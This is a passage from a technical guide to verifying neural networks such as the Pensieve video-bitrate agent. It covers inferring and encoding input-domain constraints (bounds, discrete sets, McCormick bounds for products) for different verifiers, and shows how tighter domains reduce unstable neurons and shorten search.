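Software engineers have long inferred constraints from recorded values. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) introduced Daikon, which records a program's variables while it runs and looks for statements that are true of every record. Daikon starts with a long list of candidate statements, including ranges, small sets of values, linear relations and products of two variables. It tests each candidate against the records one by one and drops it at the first counterexample.

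One program used to test Daikon adds up the numbers in an array. When it was run on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, Daikon reported that the length N always lies between 7 and 13. The program has no such limit. The range came from the choice of arrays, and it disappeared when the lengths were drawn from a different distribution. Daikon also found that N equals the size of the array, a condition the program needs but its published specification had left out. Both statements fitted all 100 runs, and only someone who understood the program could tell which one would still hold for other arrays.

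Daikon uses a statistical test to filter out coincidences. Suppose a variable never equals 0 in s records, although its values are spread over a range of r whole numbers that includes 0. If all r values were equally likely, the probability of never seeing 0 would be (1 − 1/r)ˢ. For r = 100, this probability falls below 1% after 459 records, so with a limit of 1%, Daikon would then report that the variable is never 0. The limit only helps to decide whether the pattern is worth reporting. Ernst and colleagues stress that it is not a level of confidence that the invariant holds for all inputs.

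Daikon's test for ranges can still point an engineer to a real limit. It reports a bound if the values are spread evenly up to it, or if the extreme value occurs much more often than expected, as though something had clipped larger values. Thousands of records at exactly 1.0, for example, would justify looking for a clamp in the code.

Records can also show that an assumed constraint is false. Two programmers used Daikon while extending a 563-line text-replacement program. They expected one index always to be smaller than another, but Daikon's output contradicted this. When they looked up the records that broke the expected rule, they found an index of 101 or more into an array with 100 elements. The program came with 5,542 test cases, but apparently nobody had noticed the error. If an engineer had assumed the limit of 100 without looking for the code that enforced it, a proof would have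 excluded the states in which the program failed.

### Learned rules and learned specifications

Daikon could in principle recover throughput × time = size from a log like the invented one, if the log is precise enough for the products to match the sizes. More recent methods search for rules that combine conditions. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) presents NetNomos, which learns such rules from network traffic and measurements.

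NetNomos first generates simple conditions, such as "there was no congestion" and "traffic used at least half the bandwidth at some moment". It notes which records satisfy each condition, then searches for small groups of conditions such that every record satisfies at least one. In an illustration with five records, three satisfy the bandwidth condition and the other two satisfy the no-congestion condition. All five therefore satisfy one or the other, which is the same as the rule "if there was congestion, traffic used at least half the bandwidth at some moment".

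On four datasets, Hè and colleagues recovered all but eight of the rules that they had compiled from standards and earlier research. Their method can describe separate intervals, such as "either 0 or above some value". But to keep the search manageable, they limit each condition to comparing one variable with another variable, a constant or an aggregate such as a sum, so the method cannot express the product of throughput and time.

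A larger vocabulary also produces more rules that fit the data by coincidence, and NetNomos often learns thousands of rules. For example, it learned that a server's outgoing traffic always exceeds its retransmitted traffic in both directions combined. Hè and colleagues class this rule as meaningless, and an idle server would break it because both amounts would be zero. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to filter out such rules. When GPT-4.1 had web search and access to technical documents, at least 98.1% of the rules it kept were meaningful, but it kept fewer than 76.1% of the meaningful rules. They expect better models to reject fewer good rules.

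That precision does not measure how likely a rule is to hold on new traffic. To test the filter, Hè and colleagues created meaningless rules by swapping the conclusions of sensible ones and keeping the results that still fitted the data. One result was "if the source port is 80, it is not 433", which is pointless but always true because a packet has only one source port. A verifier could safely use it. A rule that makes sense to a network engineer can still fail on another network. The risk from a false rule also depends on how the rules are used. Hè and colleagues use them to make a language model generate realistic network data, where a false rule excludes some realistic examples. In verification, a false rule can hide a violation.

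Other researchers learn the properties instead of the constraints. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications of neural networks directly from data and scores them with measures such as precision and recall. Learning specifications is easier when the data include correct answers but, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, an agent trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions to learn from. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead uses reference algorithms that experts already trust. Its tool, SpecTRA, groups similar behaviour across the references and turns it into specifications for video-streaming and congestion-control networks.

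These learned specifications belong in Q, not in D. If one is wrong, the verifier may report a violation that doesn't matter or prove a property that isn't needed.

### When to promote an inferred range to a constraint

An inferred range should become a domain constraint only when someone has found or added a mechanism that enforces it. Software verification offers a precedent. In *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, Nimmer and Ernst (2001) used Daikon to propose invariants from recorded runs, then used ESC/Java, which analyses a program without running it, to check whether they were always true.

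For the invented log, most of the inferred constraints change when the engineer looks for the mechanisms behind them. The observed buffer levels range from 5 to 38 seconds, but the player's setting allows 0 to 60, so the engineer enters 0 to 60. The log contains three bitrates, but the server offers six. In both cases, the engineer uses the data to decide what to check and takes the number in the query from the system.

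Nothing in the player stops throughput from exceeding 4.0 Mbit/s. If the proof succeeds without an upper bound, the engineer can leave the bound out. Otherwise, a developer can clamp throughput just before it enters the neural network, at 6 Mbit/s for example. Every input the network receives then satisfies the upper bound, even when the connection is far faster than any in the log. The clamp has to be in the deployed player, because a clamp that exists only in the training code doesn't limit inputs after deployment.

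Adding a clamp changes the system, so the engineer has to review the other constraints. At 20 Mbit/s, a 17.2 Mbit chunk takes 0.86 seconds to download. If the clamp reduces the throughput to 6 Mbit/s but leaves the time unchanged, their product is 5.16 Mbit. The relation throughput × time = size held for the raw measurements but is now false for the network's inputs, so the engineer must remove it from D. The agent will also treat a 20 Mbit/s connection as a 6 Mbit/s one, so the engineer should check that it still chooses sensible bitrates.

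If nobody can change the player, the range can remain only as an operating assumption, written into the property like Aurora's 5% loss limit.

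## Writing constraints in a form solvers accept

After finding a constraint and the mechanism that enforces it, an engineer writes the constraint as a formula. Nearly every verifier accepts bounds on a single feature. Fewer accept a list of permitted values, and many reject a product of two features. If the verifier rejects the exact formula, the engineer has to search either a slightly larger set of inputs, which keeps UNSAT answers valid, or a slightly smaller one, which keeps counterexamples valid.

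### Bounds and linear relations

The simplest constraint gives a feature x a lower bound l and an upper bound u:

l ≤ x ≤ u

Pensieve's buffer b has the bounds 0 ≤ b ≤ 60. A lower and an upper bound for every feature together define an *input box*. Eliyahu and colleagues describe the inputs of their queries this way and allow infinite bounds for features without a limit.

Solvers that rely on linear programming accept "≤" but not "<", so "the buffer holds less than four seconds" becomes b ≤ 4. This change only adds the value b = 4, so an UNSAT answer also holds for the original constraint.

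A linear relation involves several features, each multiplied by a constant:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ k

Pensieve has a natural example. The buffer can only contain chunks that the player has already downloaded. If r of the test video's 48 chunks are still to come and each chunk lasts four seconds, the player has downloaded 4(48 − r) seconds of video. Hence b ≤ 4(48 − r), or

b + 4r ≤ 192.

After two chunks, r is 46 and the buffer can hold at most 8 seconds, while the input box would allow 60. After 15 chunks, the buffer's capacity becomes the tighter limit, so the relation no longer rules anything out.

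An equality is a pair of inequalities, so solvers accept it too. Kazak and colleagues used equalities to describe a steady connection in their queries about Custard, another network that controls sending rates. They required every measurement to stay the same throughout the recorded history, and packets to arrive at the rate they were sent. These are scenario conditions, but they have the same form as a domain constraint. Each query took about a minute, and none found a steady state in which their ReLU version of Custard would leave its rate unchanged.

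### Discrete values

The last bitrate can take only six values, which bounds and linear relations alone cannot express. Any set of linear inequalities that allows both 300 and 750 kbps also allows 525 kbps, halfway between them.

A mixed-integer solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. With such a solver, the engineer adds one indicator pᵢ for each permitted value. Each indicator is 0 or 1, and together they sum to 1:

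p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ + p₆ = 1

x = 300p₁ + 750p₂ + 1200p₃ + 1850p₄ + 2850p₅ + 4300p₆

Exactly one indicator equals 1, and it selects the bitrate. If p₃ = 1, for example, then x = 1200. The tool by Dethise and colleagues uses an equivalent form, which keeps the same sum and requires that pᵢ = 1 exactly when x equals the i-th value. The indicators must be whole numbers, because otherwise p₁ = p₂ = 0.5 would also satisfy both equations and allow 525 kbps again.

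Mixed-integer encodings already contain variables of this kind for the neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the weighted sum a and outputs y. The encoding adds a non-negative variable t and a 0/1 variable z:

- y − t = a, with y ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0
- if z = 1, then t = 0
- if z = 0, then y = 0

For a = 3, the only solution is y = 3 and t = 0. For a = −2, the only solution is y = 0 and t = 2. In both cases, y equals max(0, a). Eliyahu and colleagues count 384 neurons in Pensieve, so six more 0/1 variables make the formula only slightly longer.

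An indicator can also describe separate intervals. In the version of Pensieve with unused bitrate slots, the size of the next chunk is either 0 or the size of a real chunk. If the real chunks at that bitrate range from 10 to 14 Mbit, one indicator p is enough:

10p ≤ x ≤ 14p

The size must be 0 when p = 0 and between 10 and 14 when p = 1. This encoding needs a finite upper limit, which the engineer can read from the video files on the server.

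Dethise and colleagues use the same device to express the property "score i is the highest of n scores". They define n indicators, where pⱼ = 1 exactly when score i is at least as high as score j. The indicators sum to n if and only if score i is the highest. The formula can omit Pensieve's final step, which turns scores into probabilities, because that step preserves the scores' order.

An SMT solver combines arithmetic with logical connectives such as "and" and "or". For such a solver, the engineer can simply list the alternatives:

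x = 300 ∨ x = 750 ∨ x = 1200 ∨ x = 1850 ∨ x = 2850 ∨ x = 4300

where ∨ means "or". Marabou, the SMT-based verifier that Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues used, has a constraint type for this purpose, and Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example* applies it to an input of a network that recognises handwritten digits.

Some verifiers accept neither indicators nor disjunction ("or"). Vehicle is a tool that translates readable specifications into verifier queries, and its documentation page *Verifying a specification* notes that such queries often don't support disjunction. With such a verifier, the engineer can run six queries, one for each value of the last bitrate. The property holds if all six are UNSAT and fails if any is SAT.

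Each discrete feature multiplies the number of queries by its number of possible values. The number of chunks remaining can take 49 values, so splitting on both features would require 6 × 49 = 294 queries. Treating the chunk count as any real number from 0 to 48 is often better. This range includes impossible values such as 17.3, but an UNSAT answer for the full range also covers every whole number in it.

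### The product of throughput and download time

For each of the eight past downloads, Pensieve receives a throughput sᵢ and a download time dᵢ. If cᵢ is the size of that chunk, then

sᵢ · dᵢ = cᵢ for i = 1, …, 8.

With throughput in Mbit/s and time in seconds, chunk size is in Mbit. A four-second chunk is about 1.2 Mbit at the lowest bitrate and 17.2 Mbit at the highest, although real sizes vary from chunk to chunk.

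The sizes of past chunks are not among the network's 25 inputs. The six size features describe the next chunk, and the inputs include the bitrate of only the most recent past chunk. For the seven older ones, the engineer can say only that cᵢ lies between the smallest and largest chunk sizes in the video. The engineer therefore also needs the relation to state some scenarios. To specify that all eight recent chunks came at the lowest bitrate, the engineer has to require every sᵢ · dᵢ to be about 1.2.

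It is safer to write the relation with a small tolerance δ:

cᵢ − δ ≤ sᵢ · dᵢ ≤ cᵢ + δ

Computers round the results of division. In standard double-precision arithmetic, dividing 1 by 49 and multiplying the result by 49 gives 0.9999999999999999, so an exact equality would exclude some measurements that the player produces.

At the start of a video, the history still contains zeros. The engineer must either write the constraint so that each pair can be two zeros or values from a real download, or verify the first few decisions separately.

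The main difficulty is that the relation multiplies two variables. If the download time is fixed at 4 seconds, the relation becomes the linear equation 4s = 17.2. When both factors can vary, the permitted pairs lie on a curve, so the problem is no longer a linear program even after fixing which neurons are on and off.

### Fixing one of the factors

In their verification tool Verily, Kazak and colleagues avoided the product of download time and throughput by fixing all eight download times in each query and bounding the throughputs to match. Besides the expectation about a nearly empty buffer, they checked whether Pensieve chooses the highest bitrate, as it should, when one chunk remains, the buffer is quite full, and the recent chunks all came at the highest bitrate in less than four seconds each.

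Checking each property took 160 queries of about 40 seconds each, or roughly 100 minutes on a laptop. Both properties failed. In 55 of the counterexamples to the full-buffer property, the agent chose the lowest bitrate.

Fixing the times shrinks the set of inputs that Verily searches. If the throughput ranges are realistic, any violation Verily finds in this set could occur in the player. One such violation is enough to refute the property, so the method suited these two cases.

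Even if all 160 queries had been UNSAT, the property could still have been false, because each query covers only one combination of eight exact download times. Queries that fix the latest download time at 2 and 3 seconds would miss a violation that occurs only when that time is between 2.3 and 2.4 seconds. Testing ten values for each of the eight times would require 10⁸ queries, which would take about 127 years at 40 seconds each, and the times between those values would still be unchecked.

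Intervals can cover what single values miss. Suppose that each download of a 17.2 Mbit chunk takes between 1 and 4 seconds. The engineer can split this range in two and calculate the matching throughputs:

| Download time (s) | Throughput (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 8.6 to 17.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.3 to 8.6 |

With two intervals for each of eight downloads, 2⁸ = 256 queries cover every combination. At 40 seconds each, they would take under three hours, though queries over intervals are likely to take longer than queries with fixed times. If all were UNSAT, the property would hold throughout the range. However, the intervals also allow impossible pairs, such as a 1-second download at 8.6 Mbit/s, which would transfer only half the chunk.

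Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed one of the dependent features in their Pensieve queries. They suggest that designers avoid closely linked inputs from the start. But Pensieve's throughput and download time together reveal the sizes of the older chunks, so a network that received only one of them would lose this information.

### McCormick bounds

A tighter alternative keeps both factors variable and bounds their product with linear inequalities, called McCormick bounds after the mathematician Garth McCormick.

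They follow from the bounds on the two factors. If s is at least l and d is at least m, then s − l and d − m are both non-negative, and so is their product:

(s − l)(d − m) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives s·d − m·s − l·d + l·m ≥ 0. Replacing s·d with the known size c leaves an inequality without any product of variables:

m·s + l·d ≤ c + l·m

The upper bounds on s and d yield three more inequalities in the same way.

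Suppose a chunk is 4 Mbit, so the throughput s and the download time d satisfy s·d = 4. Both s and d lie between 1 and 4.

| Starting point | Resulting inequality |
|---|---|
| (s − 1)(d − 1) ≥ 0 | s + d ≤ 5 |
| (4 − s)(4 − d) ≥ 0 | s + d ≤ 5 |
| (4 − s)(d − 1) ≥ 0 | 4d + s ≥ 8 |
| (s − 1)(4 − d) ≥ 0 | d + 4s ≥ 8 |

Two of the four inequalities are the same, so three remain. They bound a triangle with corners at (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1.6, 1.6), where the first number is the throughput and the second is the time. The triangle contains every pair that can occur, including (2, 2), and takes up 30% of the original square. It excludes (4, 4) and (1, 1), which would require chunks of 16 Mbit and 1 Mbit respectively.

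Every point of the triangle that is not on the curve is still impossible. The product is 2.56 at (1.6, 1.6) and 6.25 at (2.5, 2.5), which are the lowest and highest products that the three inequalities allow.

One more constraint can remove the first of these points. Two positive numbers with product 4 always have a sum of at least 4, so the engineer can add s + d ≥ 4, which raises the lowest product to about 3.56. But no linear inequality can exclude (2.5, 2.5) without also excluding a real pair. The point lies halfway between the real pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1), and any linear inequality that holds at both also holds at every point between them.

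To exclude it, the engineer has to split the range. For d between 1 and 2, the throughput must lie between 2 and 4, and the McCormick bounds become s + 2d ≤ 6, 4d + s ≥ 8 and s + d ≥ 4. For d between 2 and 4, the bounds are the same with s and d swapped. The product of s and d now ranges from about 3.56 to 4.5, and the two smaller triangles together have about a quarter of the original triangle's area. A 0/1 variable or an "or" can select the half, so a single query can cover both.

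An UNSAT answer from McCormick bounds is valid because the bounds exclude no real pair of throughput and download time. After a SAT answer, the engineer multiplies each throughput in the counterexample by its download time. If a product is not a possible chunk size, the counterexample is spurious, and a further split near that pair may remove it. McCormick bounds can therefore prove that no violation exists, which complements the fixed-time queries of Kazak and colleagues that can quickly find one.

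The method needs finite bounds for both factors, but the definition of a download time sets no maximum. The player would need a timeout or a clamp to impose one, or the proof would have to include one as an operating assumption. If the past chunk sizes also vary, c becomes another variable and the inequalities remain linear.

### Features transformed before they reach the network

Engineers usually state constraints in everyday units, but software often transforms a feature before passing it to the network. If the software only rescales the features, a linear constraint stays linear. For example, if the player divides the buffer by 10 and the number of chunks remaining by 48, the engineer substitutes b = 10b′ and r = 48r′, and the earlier relation b + 4r ≤ 192 becomes 10b′ + 192r′ ≤ 192.

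RL-Cache, the second system that Dethise and colleagues examined, decides which files a content delivery network should keep on servers near its users. Its features include a file's size and how recently and how often users have requested it, but the neural network receives transformed versions of these that an engineer can't interpret directly.

Dethise and colleagues require that the transformation turn every convex region into a finite number of convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a single axis, the convex regions are simply intervals. Three examples show how this works for one feature:

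- A logarithm turns an interval into one interval. File sizes from 1 to 1000 kB become values from 0 to 3 in base-10 logarithms.
- A permitted set becomes another set. The sizes 1, 10 and 100 kB become 0, 1 and 2.
- Converting elapsed time to the hour of the day can break up an interval. A period from 22:00 to 02:00 becomes 22 to 24 and 0 to 2.

In the last case, Dethise and colleagues split the property and verify each part separately. The original property holds only if every part does.

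The condition can fail when one feature becomes two inputs. If the software replaces a feature x with the pair (x, x²), the interval from 0 to 2 becomes a curved arc from (0, 0) to (2, 4). The straight segment between any two points on the arc leaves the arc, so the only convex pieces are single points, and there are infinitely many of them. The engineer can enclose the arc in a larger region with linear bounds, as McCormick bounds do for a product. If y is the second input, y ≤ 2x and y ≥ 2x − 1 are two suitable bounds.

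Even when the condition holds, a linear solver may not be able to use the result. If the network receives the natural logarithms u and v of two features s and d, the relation s + d ≤ 5 becomes eᵘ + eᵛ ≤ 5. This region is convex, but its boundary is curved. The problem doesn't arise for the ranges and discrete sets that Dethise and colleagues convert, because each involves only one feature.

Logarithms can also make a product constraint linear. If Pensieve received u = ln s and v = ln d in place of throughput s and download time d, the constraint s·d = c would become u + v = ln c, which is linear when the size c is known.

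Dethise and colleagues' experiments with RL-Cache provide limited evidence for the approach, since they tested "generic, trivial properties" to see how well the tool handled a more complex network. RL-Cache's neurons use a function with an exponential part, which the tool replaced with a piecewise-linear approximation. The approximation usually differed negligibly from the original, but a proof about it doesn't strictly apply to the original network.

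The engineer can also add the transformation to the network file as a first layer. Every constraint can then stay in the original units, if the verifier supports that layer's operations.

### What current verifiers accept

Mixed-integer solvers accept bounds, linear relations and 0/1 indicators. Some also accept products of variables. The commercial solver Gurobi handles them as a special case of quadratic constraints, according to its manual, and the source code of the open solver SCIP includes a component for products of two variables, *nlhdlr_bilinear.c*. An engineer who encodes Pensieve for one of these solvers can enter s·d = c directly. The solver will generally compute linear bounds for the product and split the ranges automatically, which saves the engineer work, but solving can still take a long time.

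SMT-based verifiers allow more flexible logic. According to its documentation, Marabou accepts piecewise-linear constraints on network variables, including linear relations and "or". Its second version also has a category for non-linear constraints, though Zangooei and colleagues, who used that version in 2026, describe it as a verifier for linear and piecewise-linear constraints. A verifier must also support the network's operations, and Zangooei and colleagues could not use Marabou for Pensieve because it didn't support the step that divides the 25 inputs into six groups.

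Verifiers based on bound propagation start from an input box and calculate a range for each neuron, layer by layer. A discrete input such as bitrate then becomes several boxes, one for each value. Specifications in the 2025 verification competition allowed an "or" of several such boxes (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound, a search that splits a query into smaller ones. It also uses mixed-integer programming for small networks. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines the search method of SMT solvers with approximate bounds on the network, so the categories of solver overlap.

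Relations between inputs fit less easily into this approach. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* explains that NNV, another competitor, reads a specification into a list of lower bounds, a list of upper bounds and a set of linear conditions on the outputs. This leaves no place for b + 4r ≤ 192. An engineer can get around this by adding an output g = b + 4r to the network and requiring g ≤ 192 in any counterexample. A verifier that supports multiplication inside a network could handle s·d in the same way. Other bound-propagation tools accept linear relations between inputs and can use them to tighten their bounds.

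| Constraint | Mixed-integer solver | SMT-based verifier | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Directly | Directly | Directly, as an input box |
| Linear relation | Directly | Directly | Directly in some tools, otherwise through an extra output |
| Discrete set | 0/1 indicators | "Or" | One box per value |
| Product | Directly in some solvers, otherwise McCormick bounds | Usually McCormick bounds or a fixed factor | McCormick bounds, or an extra output if the tool supports multiplication |

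VNN-LIB is a common file format for queries to these verifiers. Its first version had no formal grammar, and developers implemented incompatible variants. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a successor with a precise grammar in December 2025. In that format, part of a Pensieve query could look like this, assuming that the network receives unscaled features and that the video's chunks have between 1 and 20 Mbit:

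```
(declare-network pensieve
  (declare-input X real [1,25])
  (declare-output Y real [1,6]))

; domain constraints
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 60.0))
(assert (<= (+ X[0,1] (* 4.0 X[0,2])) 192.0))
(assert (or (== X[0,0] 300.0)  (== X[0,0] 750.0)
            (== X[0,0] 1200.0) (== X[0,0] 1850.0)
            (== X[0,0] 2850.0) (== X[0,0] 4300.0)))
(assert (>= (* X[0,10] X[0,18]) 1.0))
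(assert (<= (* X[0,10] X[0,18]) 20.0))

; scenario condition
(assert (< X[0,1] 4.0))

; violation: another bitrate scores higher than 300 kbps
(assert (or (> Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) (> Y[0,2] Y[0,0])
            (> Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (> Y[0,4] Y[0,0])
            (> Y[0,5] Y[0,0])))
```

Here X[0,0] is the last bitrate, X[0,1] is the buffer and X[0,2] is the number of chunks remaining. X[0,10] is the throughput of the most recent chunk, and X[0,18] is its download time. Operators come before their arguments, so `(* 4.0 X[0,2])` means four times the number of chunks remaining.

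In VNN-LIB, the keyword `assert` adds a condition that a counterexample must satisfy, not a condition to prove as in SystemVerilog. A domain constraint and the negated property therefore both begin with `assert`, and only the comments in the example distinguish them.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a grammar that limits how engineers can write constraints. Variables can stand only for a network's inputs, outputs and internal values. Engineers cannot declare the separate 0/1 indicators that a mixed-integer encoding uses, so they must write a discrete set as an "or". The grammar also has no "not" or "if", so they must rewrite "if A then B" as "either the opposite of A, or B".

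A verifier may not support every valid VNN-LIB query. The format permits products of variables, but a verifier can support version 2.0 without supporting non-linear arithmetic. According to Daggitt, the standard defines named subsets of the language and a common way for verifiers to report what they support. An engineer can check this report before deciding whether to write s·d directly or replace it with linear bounds.

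The word `real` in the example also affects what an UNSAT answer means. Roy and colleagues explain that it lets the verifier treat the network as a function of real numbers, although a computer runs it with rounded ones. The proof may therefore miss a violation caused by rounding. To check the rounded calculation instead, the engineer declares a type such as `float32` and needs a verifier that supports it.

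## Why a smaller input domain shortens the search

Constraining the inputs can shorten a search by narrowing the range of values each neuron can receive. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero acts as a linear function, so the verifier doesn't have to check its on and off cases separately. For the other neurons, a narrower range allows a closer approximation. The verifier can then settle more of the query by calculating bounds and has fewer cases to examine.

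### From input ranges to neuron ranges

A verifier finds the lowest possible value of a neuron's weighted sum z by taking the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. The opposite choices give the highest z. Suppose z = b − 10t, where the buffer b lies between 0 and 60 seconds and the latest download time t lies between 0 and 5 seconds. Then z lies between 0 − 50 = −50 and 60 − 0 = 60.

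Bound propagation repeats this calculation for each layer. *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains that each step yields a region containing all the values the layer can produce, and possibly some it cannot.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, distinguish three kinds of ReLU neuron by the lower bound l and upper bound u on z:

- A *stably active* neuron has l ≥ 0 and always outputs z.
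- A *stably inactive* neuron has u ≤ 0 and always outputs 0.
- An *unstable* neuron has l < 0 < u, so the bounds don't settle whether it is on or off.

Only unstable neurons need a 0/1 variable in a mixed-integer encoding, so with U of them the verifier has at most 2ᵁ on/off patterns to check. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that each neuron that becomes stable halves this worst case.

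A verifier can also enclose an unstable neuron between straight lines. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the usual choice:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α of the lower line can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The upper line and the ReLU function enclose a triangle with area −lu/2, which measures how loose the approximation is. For z = b − 10t, a buffer limit of 100 seconds gives l = −50 and u = 100, so the area is 2500. A limit of 60 seconds reduces the area to 1500, although the neuron remains unstable. The tighter approximation also narrows the ranges in later layers, because the verifier calculates those ranges from these approximations.

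### A network with three hidden neurons

The following invented network takes the buffer b and the download time t as its inputs, with t between 0 and 5 seconds:

- h₁ = ReLU(b − 70)
- h₂ = ReLU(80 − b − 2t)
- h₃ = ReLU(b − 10t)
- y = h₃ + 0.5h₂ − 3h₁ + 5

The property is that y is always above 0. Suppose the engineer first allows b to range from 0 to 100. All three neurons are then unstable, and the verifier can find a violation at b = 100 and t = 5. At that point, h₁ = 30, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 50, so y = 50 − 90 + 5 = −35.

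If the player's buffer holds only 60 seconds, this counterexample is spurious. With the constraint b ≤ 60, the sum b − 70 is at most −10, so h₁ is always 0. The sum 80 − b − 2t is at least 10, so h₂ is always active. Only h₃ is still unstable, and it cannot be negative. Therefore

y ≥ 0 + 0.5 · 10 − 0 + 5 = 10,

which proves the property without considering h₃ on and off separately. A single constraint has removed both the spurious counterexample and the need to branch.

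The bound of 10 is lower than the true minimum because it combines values that cannot occur together. The neuron h₂ equals 10 only when b = 60 and t = 5, but h₃ is then 10, not 0. Linear bounds can keep track of such connections. With α = 0.5, the lower line for h₃ is 0.5(b − 10t), and h₂ is exactly 80 − b − 2t. Substituting both gives

y ≥ 0.5b − 5t + 40 − 0.5b − t + 5 = 45 − 6t ≥ 15.

The two terms in b cancel, and 15 is the true minimum, which the network reaches at b = 50 and t = 5.

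How much a tighter limit helps depends on whether it moves a neuron's range past zero. The next table shows the same interval calculation for four buffer capacities.

| Capacity (s) | Range of b − 70 | Range of 80 − b − 2t | Range of b − 10t | Unstable neurons | Interval bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −70 to 30 | −30 to 80 | −50 to 100 | 3 | −85 | −35 |
| 80 | −70 to 10 | −10 to 80 | −50 to 80 | 3 | −25 | 5 |
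| 70 | −70 to 0 | 0 to 80 | −50 to 70 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 60 | −70 to −10 | 10 to 80 | −50 to 60 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

Lowering the capacity from 100 to 80 removes every violation but leaves all three neurons unstable. At 70, two of them become stable, and the interval bound is enough for a proof. Lowering the capacity to 60 raises the bound but doesn't make the third neuron stable.

### Branch and bound

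With a capacity of 80, the property is true, but the interval bound of −25 doesn't prove it. Linear bounds are tighter. Using b/8 as the upper line for h₁ and the best slopes for the other two neurons gives y ≥ 45 − 9.75t. At t = 5, this bound is −3.75, which still doesn't prove the property, because the upper line allows h₁ to be 6.25 at b = 50, where it is actually 0.

When bounds are inconclusive, most verifiers turn to branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes it as a search tree with the original query at the root. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, creates one subproblem with the neuron on and another with it off, and recalculates the bounds in each. If the bounds rule out a violation, it discards the subproblem. If it finds a violating input, it stops and returns SAT. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem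 again. If it discards every subproblem, it returns UNSAT.

For the network with a capacity of 80, one split on h₁ is enough:

- **h₁ off.** Here h₁ = 0, and neither h₂ nor h₃ can be negative, so y ≥ 5.
- **h₁ on.** Here b lies between 70 and 80, so b − 10t is at least 20 and h₃ is stably active. The output is y = (b − 10t) + 0.5h₂ − 3(b − 70) + 5 = 215 − 2b − 10t + 0.5h₂. This is at least 215 − 160 − 50 = 5.

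Fixing h₁ also made h₃ stable, which often happens because neurons share the same inputs.

Some verifiers instead split the range of an input, for example into b ≤ 40 and b ≥ 40. The neuron ranges are then narrower within each part, as they would be under a domain constraint. But the verifier still has to check both parts, while a domain constraint removes part of the range from the search.

Shmuel and Katz improve weak bounds in another way. Bounding each neuron separately with lines limits how accurate the result can be, so they add bounds that involve several neurons at once. In the example with a capacity of 80, one such bound is 3h₁ ≤ h₃. It is trivially true when h₁ is 0. When h₁ is on, it equals b − 70, and h₃ is at least b − 50, which is at least 3(b − 70) whenever b ≤ 80. So h₃ − 3h₁ is never negative, y is at least 5, and no split is necessary.

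Computing such bounds for every neuron takes too long in a large network, so Shmuel and Katz select a few neurons that seem likely to matter. With these bounds added, the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries about networks that recognise handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%. The bound 3h₁ ≤ h₃ depends on the input domain, because it fails when b = 100 and t = 5.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

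In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of the input domain. Their verifier checked whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could make a network misread it. In the main experiment, each pixel had a brightness between 0 and 1 and could change by at most 0.1.

The verifier was first run with three optimisations, which were then removed one at a time. One used the limit of 0.1 when calculating the neurons' ranges. Without this optimisation, the verifier calculated the ranges as if any image could occur and applied the limit only afterwards, so the query and its correct answer stayed the same.

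| | Limit used for neuron ranges | Limit applied only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to calculate ranges (s) | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Mean time to solve (s) | 0.08 | 56.47 |
| Mean total time (s) | 3.52 | 57.96 |
| Mean search nodes | 1.91 | 649.63 |
| Queries that timed out | 0% | 0.47% |

The slower version took about 16 times as long per image and explored about 340 times as many nodes, even though it could reuse the same ranges for every image and its times exclude the 3,593 seconds needed to calculate them once. The verifier therefore has to use a constraint when calculating the neurons' ranges, not just include it in the query.

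These figures are weaker evidence of how much a domain constraint would save. The experiment's domain constraint is that brightness lies between 0 and 1, and both versions used it. The limit of 0.1 is a scenario condition, and it is much narrower than most limits a system imposes on its inputs.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes and found that solving time depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total. Two networks had the same design and 4,804 ReLU neurons each, but different training. One averaged 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify. The other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network had 48,064 neurons, only 312 of them unstable, and took 46 seconds.

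The number of unstable neurons only partly explains the verification time. A network with only 500 neurons, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds to verify. The verifier could not rule out any digits in advance for this network, while it could rule out nearly seven on average for the third network.

When Tjeng and colleagues increased the permitted change per pixel, the number of unstable neurons rose in all three networks they examined, but not always smoothly. In one network, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1, the number rose sharply just beyond 0.102. A small change to an input limit can therefore have a large effect if many neurons are close to becoming unstable, or almost none if few are.

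### Shrinking a box with a linear constraint

A linear relation between inputs can sometimes shrink the input box. Clip-and-Verify, a method Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, does this during the search and is part of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

Its simpler version, called relaxed clipping, takes a linear constraint

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ k

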